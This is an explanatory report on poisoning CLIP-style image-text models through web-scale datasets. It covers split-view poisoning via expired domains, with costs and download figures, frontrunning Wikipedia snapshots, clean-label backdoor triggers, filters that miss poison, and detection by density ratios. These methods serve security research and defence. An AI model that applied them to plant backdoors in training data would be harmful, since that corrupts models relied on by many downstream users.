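# How serious a threat is web-scale poisoning of multimodal foundation models?

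## What is web-scale poisoning, and what would make it a real threat?

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Web-scale poisoning targets training sets of millions to billions of items that software collects automatically from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Multimodal foundation models are large general-purpose models trained on more than one kind of data, here images and text. They are an obvious target because developers have often trained them on image-caption pairs that strangers put online for other reasons.

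### How CLIP learns from captions

Much of the research on poisoning such models concerns CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI first released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can measure how close an image is to a sentence.

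*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes the training. OpenAI gathered 400 million image-caption pairs from public sources on the internet, looking for captions that contained any of 500,000 search terms. The model was then trained on batches of these pairs. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches between an image and a caption, of which N are correct. Each step adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of the N correct pairs point in more similar directions and those of the N² − N incorrect pairs point in less similar ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible matches per batch. Pictures of dogs appear with the word "dog" often enough that the embeddings of the two end up close together, without anyone supplying a definition of a dog.

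This allows zero-shot classification, which means labelling images without further training. The user writes candidate descriptions ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), the text encoder embeds them, and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling, Radford and colleagues used this method to match a well-known older classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that classifier was trained on.

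CLIP's encoders also have a life outside CLIP:

- Developers feed its image embeddings into small classifiers of their own, trained for some narrower job.
- Its image encoder can serve as the visual front end of chatbots that accept pictures, such as LLaVA, as *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes.
- Its text encoder turns the user's prompt into a signal that steers image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and *Generative Models* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for that job.
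- Dataset builders use it to score how well a caption fits an image, and throw out the pairs that score badly.

Training is vulnerable because captions are the only supervision, and nothing in the procedure checks whether they are true. Ordinary mistakes do surprisingly little damage, presumably because they push the model in different directions and mostly cancel out, whereas poisoned examples all push it toward the same error. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noting that large models tolerate a lot of random noise, yet a minuscule amount of deliberately chosen noise can produce a specific mistake.

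### Why nobody looks at the pictures

Web-scale datasets are too large for people to check by hand. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, has 5.8 billion image-caption pairs. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that one person working full time would need 781 years to look at each image for one second. Paying a crowd to do it would defeat the purpose of using web data, which is attractive because nobody has to label it. According to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, no crowdworkers helped curate it. COYO-700M, from the Korean company Kakao Brain, has 747 million pairs, and the *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* describes the process as fully automated.

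Most of the captions come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image for people who use screen readers. Buschek and Thorp found that shop owners often write it to rank higher in search results.

Software does some cleaning. LAION-5B kept an English image-text pair only if its CLIP similarity score exceeded 0.28, and COYO's builders dropped tiny images, very short texts and duplicates. But Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that developers designed such steps to remove obvious junk, not to stop attacks.

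How builders publish a dataset matters as much as how they clean it. LAION-400M, LAION-5B, COYO-700M and Conceptual Captions (an older set of about 3 million pairs) are all URL-list datasets, which consist of links and captions, so each user has to download the images. In *Questions, answered*, LAION describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". It downloaded the images once to compute similarity scores, then discarded them. According to the LAION-5B datasheet, there is no guarantee that the linked images will continue to exist, and no archive of the originals. The list stays fixed, but the images at those links can change, so two people who download the same dataset a year apart may train on different images.

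An archived crawl, by contrast, is a fixed copy of the pages it collected. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008, publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. Its raw files cannot change once written, so everyone who downloads a given crawl gets the same data. An attacker must have the harmful content online when the crawler visits the page, and later changes to the page don't affect that crawl.

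This protection is weaker for images. Sebastian Nagel (2023), a Common Crawl engineer, explained in the mailing-list thread *Get the links to all files of a certain type* that the crawler tries hard to avoid fetching images but keeps the pages that link to them. According to a 2018 Common Crawl notice, images made up roughly 0.5% of what it collected. LAION-5B and COYO-700M both started from Common Crawl, which supplied fixed captions and links, but the images themselves still had to come from the live web.

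That gap allows split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes the image behind a listed link after the dataset is compiled but before a user downloads it. The attacker cannot change the caption, but can choose which captions to exploit.

### What poison is supposed to do

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, and its categories apply fairly easily to image-text models.

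Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify one input. Suppose a restaurant uses the same photograph of its front window on every booking site, and a rival wants image-search tools to label that photograph "abandoned building". The attack should not change how the tools label any other restaurant picture, including other pictures of this restaurant.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, an object or a phrase. For example, a seller of banned fireworks might want an online marketplace's image checker to classify any photo with a small orange sticker in the corner as "children's toy". The sticker works even on photos taken after the model was trained, which makes a backdoor more flexible than targeted poisoning. The checker behaves normally when the sticker is absent, so routine testing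 would not reveal the problem.

Other attacks only degrade a model's general performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Someone angry about scraping might fill thousands of pages with miscaptioned pictures, such as lasagne labelled as bicycles, hoping that a photo app trained on them gets worse at everything. NIST notes that developers can usually detect these attacks by monitoring ordinary accuracy figures, because the attacks work by lowering accuracy.

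Targeted and backdoor attacks face an extra complication with CLIP. In a conventional classifier, the attacker mislabels an image and training forces the model to fit that label. CLIP has no fixed labels. Carlini and Terzis explain that the attacker can only try to move an image's embedding towards the wrong descriptions and hope that a system later built on the encoder will misinterpret the image. Training might even fit the false pairs by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder, which wouldn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis's attacks worked anyway, but poisoning an encoder clearly doesn't guarantee a harmful outcome.

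### The chain from web page to harm

For poisoning to do real harm, all of the following have to hold.

1. Someone wants to do it, and prefers it to easier ways of getting the same result.
2. That person manages to place the poison somewhere a dataset builder or a trainer will look.
3. The crawler or downloader collects it while it is there.
4. It survives curation, meaning the filtering, removal of duplicates and rewriting of captions that come before training.
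5. The model learns the association that the attacker intended.
6. The behaviour persists through later training and engineering into a product that people use.
7. The attacker can exploit the behaviour in that product and gain something by it. (For a saboteur, the damage may be gain enough.)

These probabilities multiply. To use invented numbers, if an attempt had a 70% chance of getting past each step, given that it had got past the earlier ones, it would succeed about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed a little under half the time. But people can try a cheap attack many times, and a hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a single good filter might stop all of them, so neither calculation should be given much weight. They do show why a strong result about one step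 is compatible with either a high or a low estimate of the overall risk.

Researchers have mostly studied the steps one or two at a time. Carlini and colleagues complained in 2023 that researchers in a vast literature assume the attacker can alter the training data, then study what would follow. Their own main contribution was on placement. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M would have cost about $60. They also trained a CLIP model on a copy of the data they had altered, which connected placement to learning in simulation. Nobody put that model into a product, and a security researcher's willingness to run an experiment is weak evidence that a criminal would find the attack worthwhile.

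Work on text models follows a similar pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poison samples needed hardly grows with the size of the model, which is an important finding about learning. But the paper notes in its ethics statement that it does not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because it does not show that the poison persists through realistic post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

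The evidence for even a single step can be weaker than it looks. Researchers usually measure the learning step by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that studies of targeted poisoning average this rate over randomly chosen targets, even though some targets are much harder to poison than others. The rate for the particular target an attacker has in mind could be far lower or higher than the average.

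### What would count as a confirmed attack

Confirming a case would require evidence that someone poisoned the data intentionally, that a model was trained on the poisoned data, and that the poison changed the model's behaviour.

Intent matters because the web is full of harmful and mislabelled material that nobody put there to influence a model. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, which had been public for more than a year and a half, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August. This was a serious failure of curation, but it would count as poisoning only if someone had planted the images to change a model. The episode does suggest that bad content can remain in a well-known dataset for a long time before anyone reports it.

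Distributing a dataset as a list of URLs makes split-view poisoning possible, and also tends to make it hard to prove that a developer downloaded poisoned data. A bad link in the list shows only what a downloader could have received. The content a developer actually received depends on the day of the download, and with no official archive, the only proof may be the developer's own copy, if it kept one.

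NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible. It can begin only after somebody notices the misbehaviour, which for a backdoor means that somebody other than the attacker has to come across the trigger. The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this is expensive for a large model and impossible for an outsider who lacks the data.

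### Three views of the danger

One view is that the threat is immediate. Carlini and Terzis argued in 2021 that, with so much unreviewed data, there was a high chance of at least one adversary. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats in generative AI, states that "Web-scale poisoning is practical", citing the $60 estimate as an example. That estimate concerns placement, so the claim depends on the assumption that the later steps follow.

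Others think the threat is mostly theoretical. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), writing about language models, argues that researchers have not properly justified the access to training data they assume attackers have, and that a model's many stages of training make the result of an attack even less certain. This objection is weaker for public lists of links, where Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could gain access, than for data a company keeps private. NIST seems to support both views. It calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, but accepts elsewhere in the same document that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

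According to the third view, the danger has moved from datasets to reused models. Developers often start from a checkpoint, a file of trained weights published by someone else, and an attacker who tampers with a popular one doesn't have to get past a crawler or a filter. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), reusing pretrained parts such as image encoders amplifies the risk. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, likewise stress that one backdoored encoder can affect many classifiers built on top of it. This view is compatible with either of the others, since a checkpoint's maker may have planted a backdoor on purpose or picked it up unknowingly from the web.

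## Can an outsider get poisoned images into a web-scale dataset?

The obvious way to get poisoned images into a training set is to put a miscaptioned picture on a web page. The attacker controls both image and caption, but can't be sure that a crawler will visit the page or that a dataset builder will keep the picture. This method also can't add images to a list that already exists, such as CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links from DataComp, a competition in designing training sets for CLIP models. CommonPool came out in April 2023 and draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, according to Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

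Carlini and colleagues avoided both problems with split-view poisoning, in which the attacker takes over a link already on a list instead of trying to add a new one.

### Buying lapsed domains

The holder of a domain name leases it, and if the payments stop, the name eventually goes back on sale. The next buyer then controls what every address under that name returns.

Suppose a garden centre put 300 photos of roses on its website in 2016, a dataset builder listed their URLs in 2021, and the garden centre closed in 2022. A stranger who buys the domain can now serve pictures of something else at those URLs. The dataset will still pair the new pictures with the old captions, such as "pink climbing rose in full bloom".

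The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the images, because the domain keeps serving the poisoned ones for as long as someone pays for its registration. The attack works only on people who download the images after the domain changes owners.

Buying expired domains takes little skill, and criminals have long done it for other purposes, such as impersonating defunct banks or spreading malware through abandoned software libraries. Someone who still runs a website listed in the dataset can also swap its images, as can someone who breaks into the site. Carlini and colleagues didn't measure those two routes, so their figures understate how much of a dataset outsiders could reach.

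Although the captions are fixed, an attacker can still find enough suitable ones for some targets. To simulate an attack, the researchers needed 1,000 captions containing a given word (such as "apple") on domains that were for sale. They found enough for ten words, on domains costing no more than $1,000 in total. But they chose those ten words because the captions were available. An attacker looking for captions that name a minor politician or a small company might find very few.

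### How much was for sale

In May and again in August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist. They then checked whether a registrar would sell it, excluding names held by speculators, who tend to charge a lot and are slow to deal with. They ranked the remaining domains by how many listed images a buyer would control per dollar.

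In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images, about 2.9 million out of 408 million, were on expired domains. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of the dataset, or about 204,000 images. The often-quoted $60 would have bought the cheapest 0.01%, about 40,800 images, for a year. It could have bought that many because some abandoned websites had hosted a lot of images.

| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | The same in images | Downloads per month (at least) |
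|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| PubFig (photos of celebrities) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

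Older datasets tend to have lost more of their domains to expiry, but even a new dataset can include expired domains. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day Kakao Brain released it, and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Kakao Brain had spent nearly a year collecting the data, which gave some of the earliest domains time to expire before the release.

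These percentages can mislead when datasets differ in size. PubFig looks far more exposed than LAION-2B-en, but $1,000 would have bought about 190 images in PubFig and more than 200,000 in LAION-2B-en. Which dataset's exposure matters more depends on whether a model responds to the share of poison in its training data or to the number of poisoned examples.

### Who would have received the poison

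A poisoned link is harmless if nobody downloads from it. Several of these lists were years old by the time of the study, so everyone who wanted the images might already have had them.

To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers unrelated to the datasets. To separate out dataset downloads, they used a strict test: a single internet address had to request at least 90% of the listed images they controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains, and at least half of its requests had to be for listed images.

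Across all the datasets combined, over 800 downloads passed. (The paper is inconsistent about the period: it says the server ran for twelve months, but it gives the total for six.) The researchers answered every request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing, but they could have poisoned all of these downloads.

This counts downloads, and some of the people who downloaded the data may never have trained a model. But the test would have missed any team that spread its download over several internet addresses, which a well-equipped team is more likely to do.

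LAION-400M was downloaded at least ten times a month, or 120 times a year, so an attacker who spent $60 on domains would have paid about 50 cents per download. The attacker couldn't choose who downloaded it, however, so split-view poisoning looks much better suited to someone who would accept any victim than to someone with a specific target. To harm a particular company, the attacker had to hope that it would download this list within the year and that it hadn't kept an earlier copy.

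People downloaded the largest lists less often than some of the small ones. The researchers found that users rarely download every image in a list of billions and mostly use such lists as a source for smaller ones, such as LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive pictures from LAION-5B. An attacker who controls a domain in the larger list also controls any of that domain's links that end up in the smaller one.

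### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

The same paper describes a second attack, frontrunning, which targets datasets built from archived copies. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its articles twice a month, and the copying job works through them in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A vandal who edits the article shortly beforehand gets the edit into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards.

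They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into a median of 8.2% of articles across the other languages they studied. Both figures assume that nobody blocks the attacker's accounts or limits the rate of editing, so a real attempt would fall well short of them. The researchers made no edits themselves. As one remedy, they proposed that Wikipedia hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections made in the meantime, which they expected would raise the share of vandalism caught in time from 50% to 90%.

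Frontrunning is mainly a problem for language models, because the snapshots supply training sets with article text. Someone training on a list of image links has to fetch the pictures separately, at a time the attacker can't predict, and an editor will probably have undone the change long before then. A well-timed edit might still get a few false captions into a crawl, but that is little compared with the tens of thousands of images an attacker can get for $60.

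### Fingerprints, and what they cost

Split-view poisoning has a simple technical fix. When the builder first downloads an image, it computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, and publishes the hash next to the link. Later users hash the file they download and discard it if the two hashes differ. It is practically impossible to make a different image with the same hash. The fix works only if someone computed the hash before the attack, because a hash computed afterward would match the poisoned image.

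Images also change for harmless reasons. Websites recompress, resize or crop their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes alters the fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files for Conceptual Captions with a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched. A strict check would therefore have thrown out 1.8 million available images, compared with the roughly 2,600 images held on the domains on sale for $1,000.

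A more recent test on documents found losses of the same order. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset of German academic web pages, published as links, and reports an attempt in August 2026 to download a sample of the originals again. About 40% of the PDF files were still retrievable, and 56% of those were identical to the archived version. A user who required exact matches would have kept 23% of the PDFs.

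COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which are looser fingerprints that stay roughly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Carlini and colleagues don't regard them as a real defence, because an attacker can deliberately construct a different image that passes the check, which doesn't happen in ordinary website maintenance.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool's list also includes image hashes, according to Hong and colleagues. Hashes help only if someone checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one per dataset verified them.

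The main program for downloading images from the large image-text lists is img2dataset, a free tool that made roughly three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option that compares each downloaded image's hash with the published one. In the documentation for version 1.47.0, this option is off by default, although the program computes the hashes anyway. The documentation recommends the option to people who "want to be extra safe" and mentions that it will also reject some good images. DataComp's instructions for downloading CommonPool use the same program and don't mention hash checks.

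Download records suggest that few people switch the option on. Hong and colleagues fetched a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool links in April 2025, using the default settings. About 21% failed, most commonly because of missing files, refused access and unknown domain names. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger crawl of links from the same project, which had processed 372 million of them by April 2026. It fetched 76% successfully, and the main reasons for failure were again refused access, missing files and unknown domains. If either team had rejected every altered image, such images would probably rank high among the failures, judging by what happened to Conceptual Captions, although those links had had five years to change rather than two or three.

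Reviewers for a security conference accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it, and that three more had appeared without it since they first posted the paper. They added that LAION had made its hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Their reply has held up well, because although the protection now exists for most of the best-known lists, the main program for downloading them leaves it off.

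### The lists since 2023

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford report on suspected child abuse images. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 and has about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION worked with child-protection organisations to compare its list with more than 16 million fingerprints of known illegal images and web addresses, and removed 2,236 links, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). The search was for known illegal material, so it wouldn't have found lapsed domains. The remaining domains have now had two more years to lapse.

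LAION-5B was already influential by then. Hong and colleagues note that the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of it. CommonPool is more than twice the size of LAION-5B and overlaps with it substantially, since both started from Common Crawl.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 count of buyable domains, so the $60 price is several years old. It could be lower now because more domains will have expired, or higher because speculators or others may have bought the best ones, particularly since the paper drew attention to them.

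The closest recent figure comes from the crawl by Oh and colleagues, in which 10.9 million links, or 2.9% of those processed, failed because the domain name was unknown. That is higher than the share on expired domains in any of the image-text datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, but the two figures aren't equivalent. Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups on different occasions, while a fast crawl can fail to find a working domain. According to the img2dataset documentation, a computer's default settings usually can't handle that many lookups. Many expired domains are also not for sale, or not cheaply. Still, if only 1% of those 10.9 million images were on domains that anyone could buy for a few dollars each, an attacker could control about 109,000 of them, and the crawl had covered only 40% of its target list.

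Other figures on dead links are even less informative about domains that can be bought. Hong and colleagues found that 1.5 million of their failed links belonged to websites from which they couldn't download a single image. For the five largest of those sites, however, the most common error was a refusal of access, which means somebody was still running the server. The largest displayed a login page.

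### Keeping the pictures

A dataset builder can avoid split-view poisoning altogether by distributing the images instead of links to them. Copyright usually prevents this, along with privacy and the cost of storing the images, which total several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B.

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 12.4 million images, mostly from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature-observation site iNaturalist. The dataset avoids the copyright problem by using only images whose sources mark them as public domain or free of all rights. Its makers control where the images are stored, so a later change at the source doesn't affect what users receive. If someone flags an image as problematic, the makers can replace it with a similar one and record the change.

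They also waited two weeks between listing images from Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist and downloading them, so that volunteer moderators would have time to remove anything unsuitable. Carlini and colleagues recommended a similar delay for Wikipedia snapshots to defend against poisoning, though the motive here was general quality.

An attacker could still upload poisoned images to Wikimedia Commons before the next collection, but this is much less attractive than buying a domain. The images would have to get past moderators who look at them, and then through the dataset makers' own selection, which kept about a third of the 38 million images they downloaded. The attacker also can't control the captions, because a model writes new ones.

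Public Domain 12M's drawback is its small size. It is as large as Conceptual 12M, which is enough for some purposes, but it has only about 0.2% as many images as LAION-5B and 0.1% as many as CommonPool. Meyer and colleagues also acknowledge that it over-represents Western countries and older material. Someone who wants hundreds of millions of varied, recent photographs for free still has to download them from links.

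### Who still downloads from lists

Many researchers download training images from their original links. The corpus that Oh and colleagues released in 2026 has new captions for about 490 million images, roughly nine-tenths of which come from CommonPool, Conceptual 12M and selections from LAION's datasets. The release contains only captions, so anyone who wants to train on it and doesn't already have the images will have to download them, in most cases from the original links.

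*Theia* (2026) describes a smaller case, an effort to collect 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset of disasters and accidents that its makers distribute as links. So many of the links were dead that the team wrote a downloader that replaced each failed link with another from the list until it had enough pictures. The downloader guards against incomplete files and error pages served as images. These checks establish that a picture arrived intact, but not that it is the picture the dataset's makers saw.

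Some users are aware of the problem. For *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) could still download 9.8 million images from the 12.8-million-link sample of CommonPool. They point out that the owner of an address may have replaced the original image, which exposes anyone who downloads the dataset to poisoning.

It is hard to tell how many people are exposed in this way. Hong and colleagues cite a counter on Hugging Face, the website that distributes CommonPool, which showed 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. Most of these must be downloads of the list of links, or of parts of it. Hong and colleagues infer that users have crawled all the links more than two million times, but the true number must be far lower. The images in the full version take up 450 terabytes, and Carlini and colleagues saw only a handful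 of complete downloads a month for lists a fraction of that size.

The known users are mainly university groups and open research projects. DataComp's organisers intended CommonPool for academic research and don't endorse its use in commercial products, but the licence on the list allows it. Hong and colleagues found several posts on the project's GitHub page from people who said they were downloading the dataset for a company. It isn't clear from the posts whether those companies wanted it for research or for a product to sell.

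## Do filtering and recaptioning remove the poison before training?

Before training, most developers discard a large part of the images they have downloaded, and many replace the captions. These steps would probably stop a careless attacker, but it is much less clear that they would stop a careful one, because developers designed them to make models more accurate and have rarely tested them against poison.

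### Filters built for accuracy

DataComp's filtering contest shows how this works, because it holds everything else fixed. Each entrant gets the same pool of image-text pairs and chooses which to keep. A standard recipe then trains a CLIP model on them, and 38 tests measure how good the model is. *Devil in the Number* (2023) gives results for several standard filters on the smallest pool:

| Filter | Pairs kept | Share of pool | ImageNet accuracy |
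|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 million | 100% | 2.5% |
| Basic rules (such as language and image size) | 3.0 million | 23% | 3.0% |
| LAION's rules | 1.3 million | 10% | 3.1% |
| Best 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 million | 30% | 5.1% |

The accuracies are low because the training runs are tiny, but discarding 70% of the data still doubled the accuracy, which explains why developers filter so heavily. Someone who plants poison in a raw crawl will probably lose much of it, if only because filters discard most of the crawl.

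Newer filters are designed more directly for the same goal. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes one that uses ImageNet's training images to learn which pairs to keep. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent writes a filter, receives the resulting test score and revises its work. But a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary tests, so a filter that let every poisoned pair through could still get the top score. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call quality and malicious influence "different targets".

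Split-view poisoning can also evade filters because of its timing. In the attack that Carlini and colleagues simulated, the attacker swaps the image after LAION has scored the original, so LAION's similarity threshold is never applied to the poisoned one. Any scores or safety tags published with the list describe the original images, which may have been replaced. Only a filter that the trainer runs on the freshly downloaded files can catch the poisoned image.

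### What each step would catch

The most promising of the standard steps is the similarity filter, which keeps the image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP scores. It should remove the crudest poison, such as a photo of a lorry captioned "pink climbing rose".

However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* that the scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap substantially. They could confidently sort the pairs with the highest and lowest scores, but no cut-off separated the ones in between. This is presumably partly because the alt text in clean pairs often matches the image poorly, as when a picture of a sofa is captioned "free delivery this weekend".

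Some poisoned pairs have accurate captions. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that show the target. The fireworks seller would publish photos of toys, each with an orange sticker in the corner and the caption "children's toy". The model could learn to associate the sticker with toys, and a similarity filter would give these pairs good scores. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes a poisoning attack on chatbots that accept pictures, in which an AI model writes captions to match the images.

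The filter may also be compromised. According to *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), a filtering model's performance depends mainly on the quality of its training data. If that data contained the same poison, the filter could learn the same backdoor, and would then score a picture with the trigger as an excellent match for the attacker's caption.

Nobody seems to have published a test that planted poison in CommonPool, ran DataComp's standard filters and counted what was left. This is surprising, since training and testing a model on the smallest pool takes about four hours on one modern GPU. The nearest result is in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), where targeted poisoning still succeeded 54% of the time after a cleaning step had discarded at least three-quarters of the poison. A filter that removes most of the poison may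 therefore not prevent the attack.

Removing duplicates should help against targeted poisoning, which typically pairs one picture with many different captions that contain the target word. Keeping only one copy of the picture removes all but one of these pairs. An attacker could vary the copies, though this would probably weaken the attack. Removing duplicates helps much less against backdoors, because the poisoned pictures can differ in everything except the trigger.

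Safety filters are designed to detect content such as nudity, violence and known illegal images, so they miss a poisoned picture of a toy or a restaurant. They can still remove poison by chance. One attack that Carlini and colleagues simulated was meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a particular picture as sexual content. It used captions from entries that LAION's index had already tagged as unsafe, so a trainer who dropped all the tagged entries would also have dropped the poison.

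Quality filters appear to be nearly useless for removing poison. In 2025, researchers tested two filters on poisoned images meant for image generators, with each filter set to discard 5% of clean image-caption pairs. The image-quality filter removed 6% of the poison and the caption-quality filter removed 1%, so neither did meaningfully better than discarding pairs at random.

### Looking for sparse neighbourhoods

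*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built specifically for poison. Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data, including the poison, and then examine where the model places each image relative to others.

A model that has learned a backdoor puts images with the trigger in a dense cluster, far from all other images. But the method compares each image only with a random batch of about 2,000 others. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch will rarely contain two of them, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually all clean and far away.

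To measure this, choose a number k (Huang and colleagues used 16) and let d(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. Then:

density ratio of q = the average of d(q) / d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of q

A ratio near 1 means q's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours. If d(q) is 0.9 and each neighbour's own distance is 0.3, the ratio is 3, and q looks suspicious.

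Huang and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions with ten attacks. They measured AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The AUC ranged from 97.1% to almost 100% with a ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, and from 71% to 98.5% with a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type.

Some of the poor results with the ViT came from attacks that had mostly failed, which left little to detect. But on one attack that succeeded 96% of the time, the AUC was only 88%, compared with 99.7% for the plain distance d(q). Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any model on it, which seems sensible because the defender chooses the detector.

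Even when a detection score has a high AUC, most of the images it flags can be clean. For the simplest backdoor, a threshold that caught 95% of the poison also flagged 0.25% of the clean images. In the 2.3 million pairs that Huang and colleagues could still download, that is about 5,700 clean images and about 220 poisoned ones. So the score is poor evidence that anyone has attacked a dataset, but it can still be a good guide to what to discard, because a trainer can do without some clean images.

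They tested this by scoring the pairs with a refined version of the ratio, discarding the highest-scoring 10%, and retraining from scratch. Attacks that had succeeded 67% to 100% of the time now succeeded less than 1% of the time in seven of nine cases. The exceptions were a trigger that changed the colours of the whole photo (9.6%) and a combination of several triggers with several targets (15%). ImageNet accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

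Accuracy held up partly because much of the discarded data was junk. When Huang and colleagues scanned the original dataset, without any planted poison, the highest-scoring images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". These were still paired with the captions of the missing pictures, the same kind of mismatch that split-view poisoning creates deliberately.

They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption, about 0.03% of the data, which is three times the share of poison that was enough for the simplest backdoor. From a public model trained on Conceptual 12M, they reconstructed a cake-like pattern that made the model choose the cake caption for 99% of ImageNet pictures. As a check, they repeated this on their own model with a caption about great white sharks, and those patterns worked at most 45% of the time, compared with 92% for the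 cake. Earlier curation had evidently missed several hundred near-copies of one picture, even though the dataset is well known and fairly small.

### Billions of pairs and a better-informed attacker

Scanning Conceptual Captions took 15 minutes on four A100 data-centre GPUs. Because the method compares each image only with one batch, the compute needed should grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, scanning the 5.5 billion pairs of Re-LAION-5B would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, which anyone who can train on that much data could afford.

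But those 15 minutes exclude training the first model on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours. At web scale, the developer would need close to a second full training run, unless a model that took less compute to train were good enough for detection.

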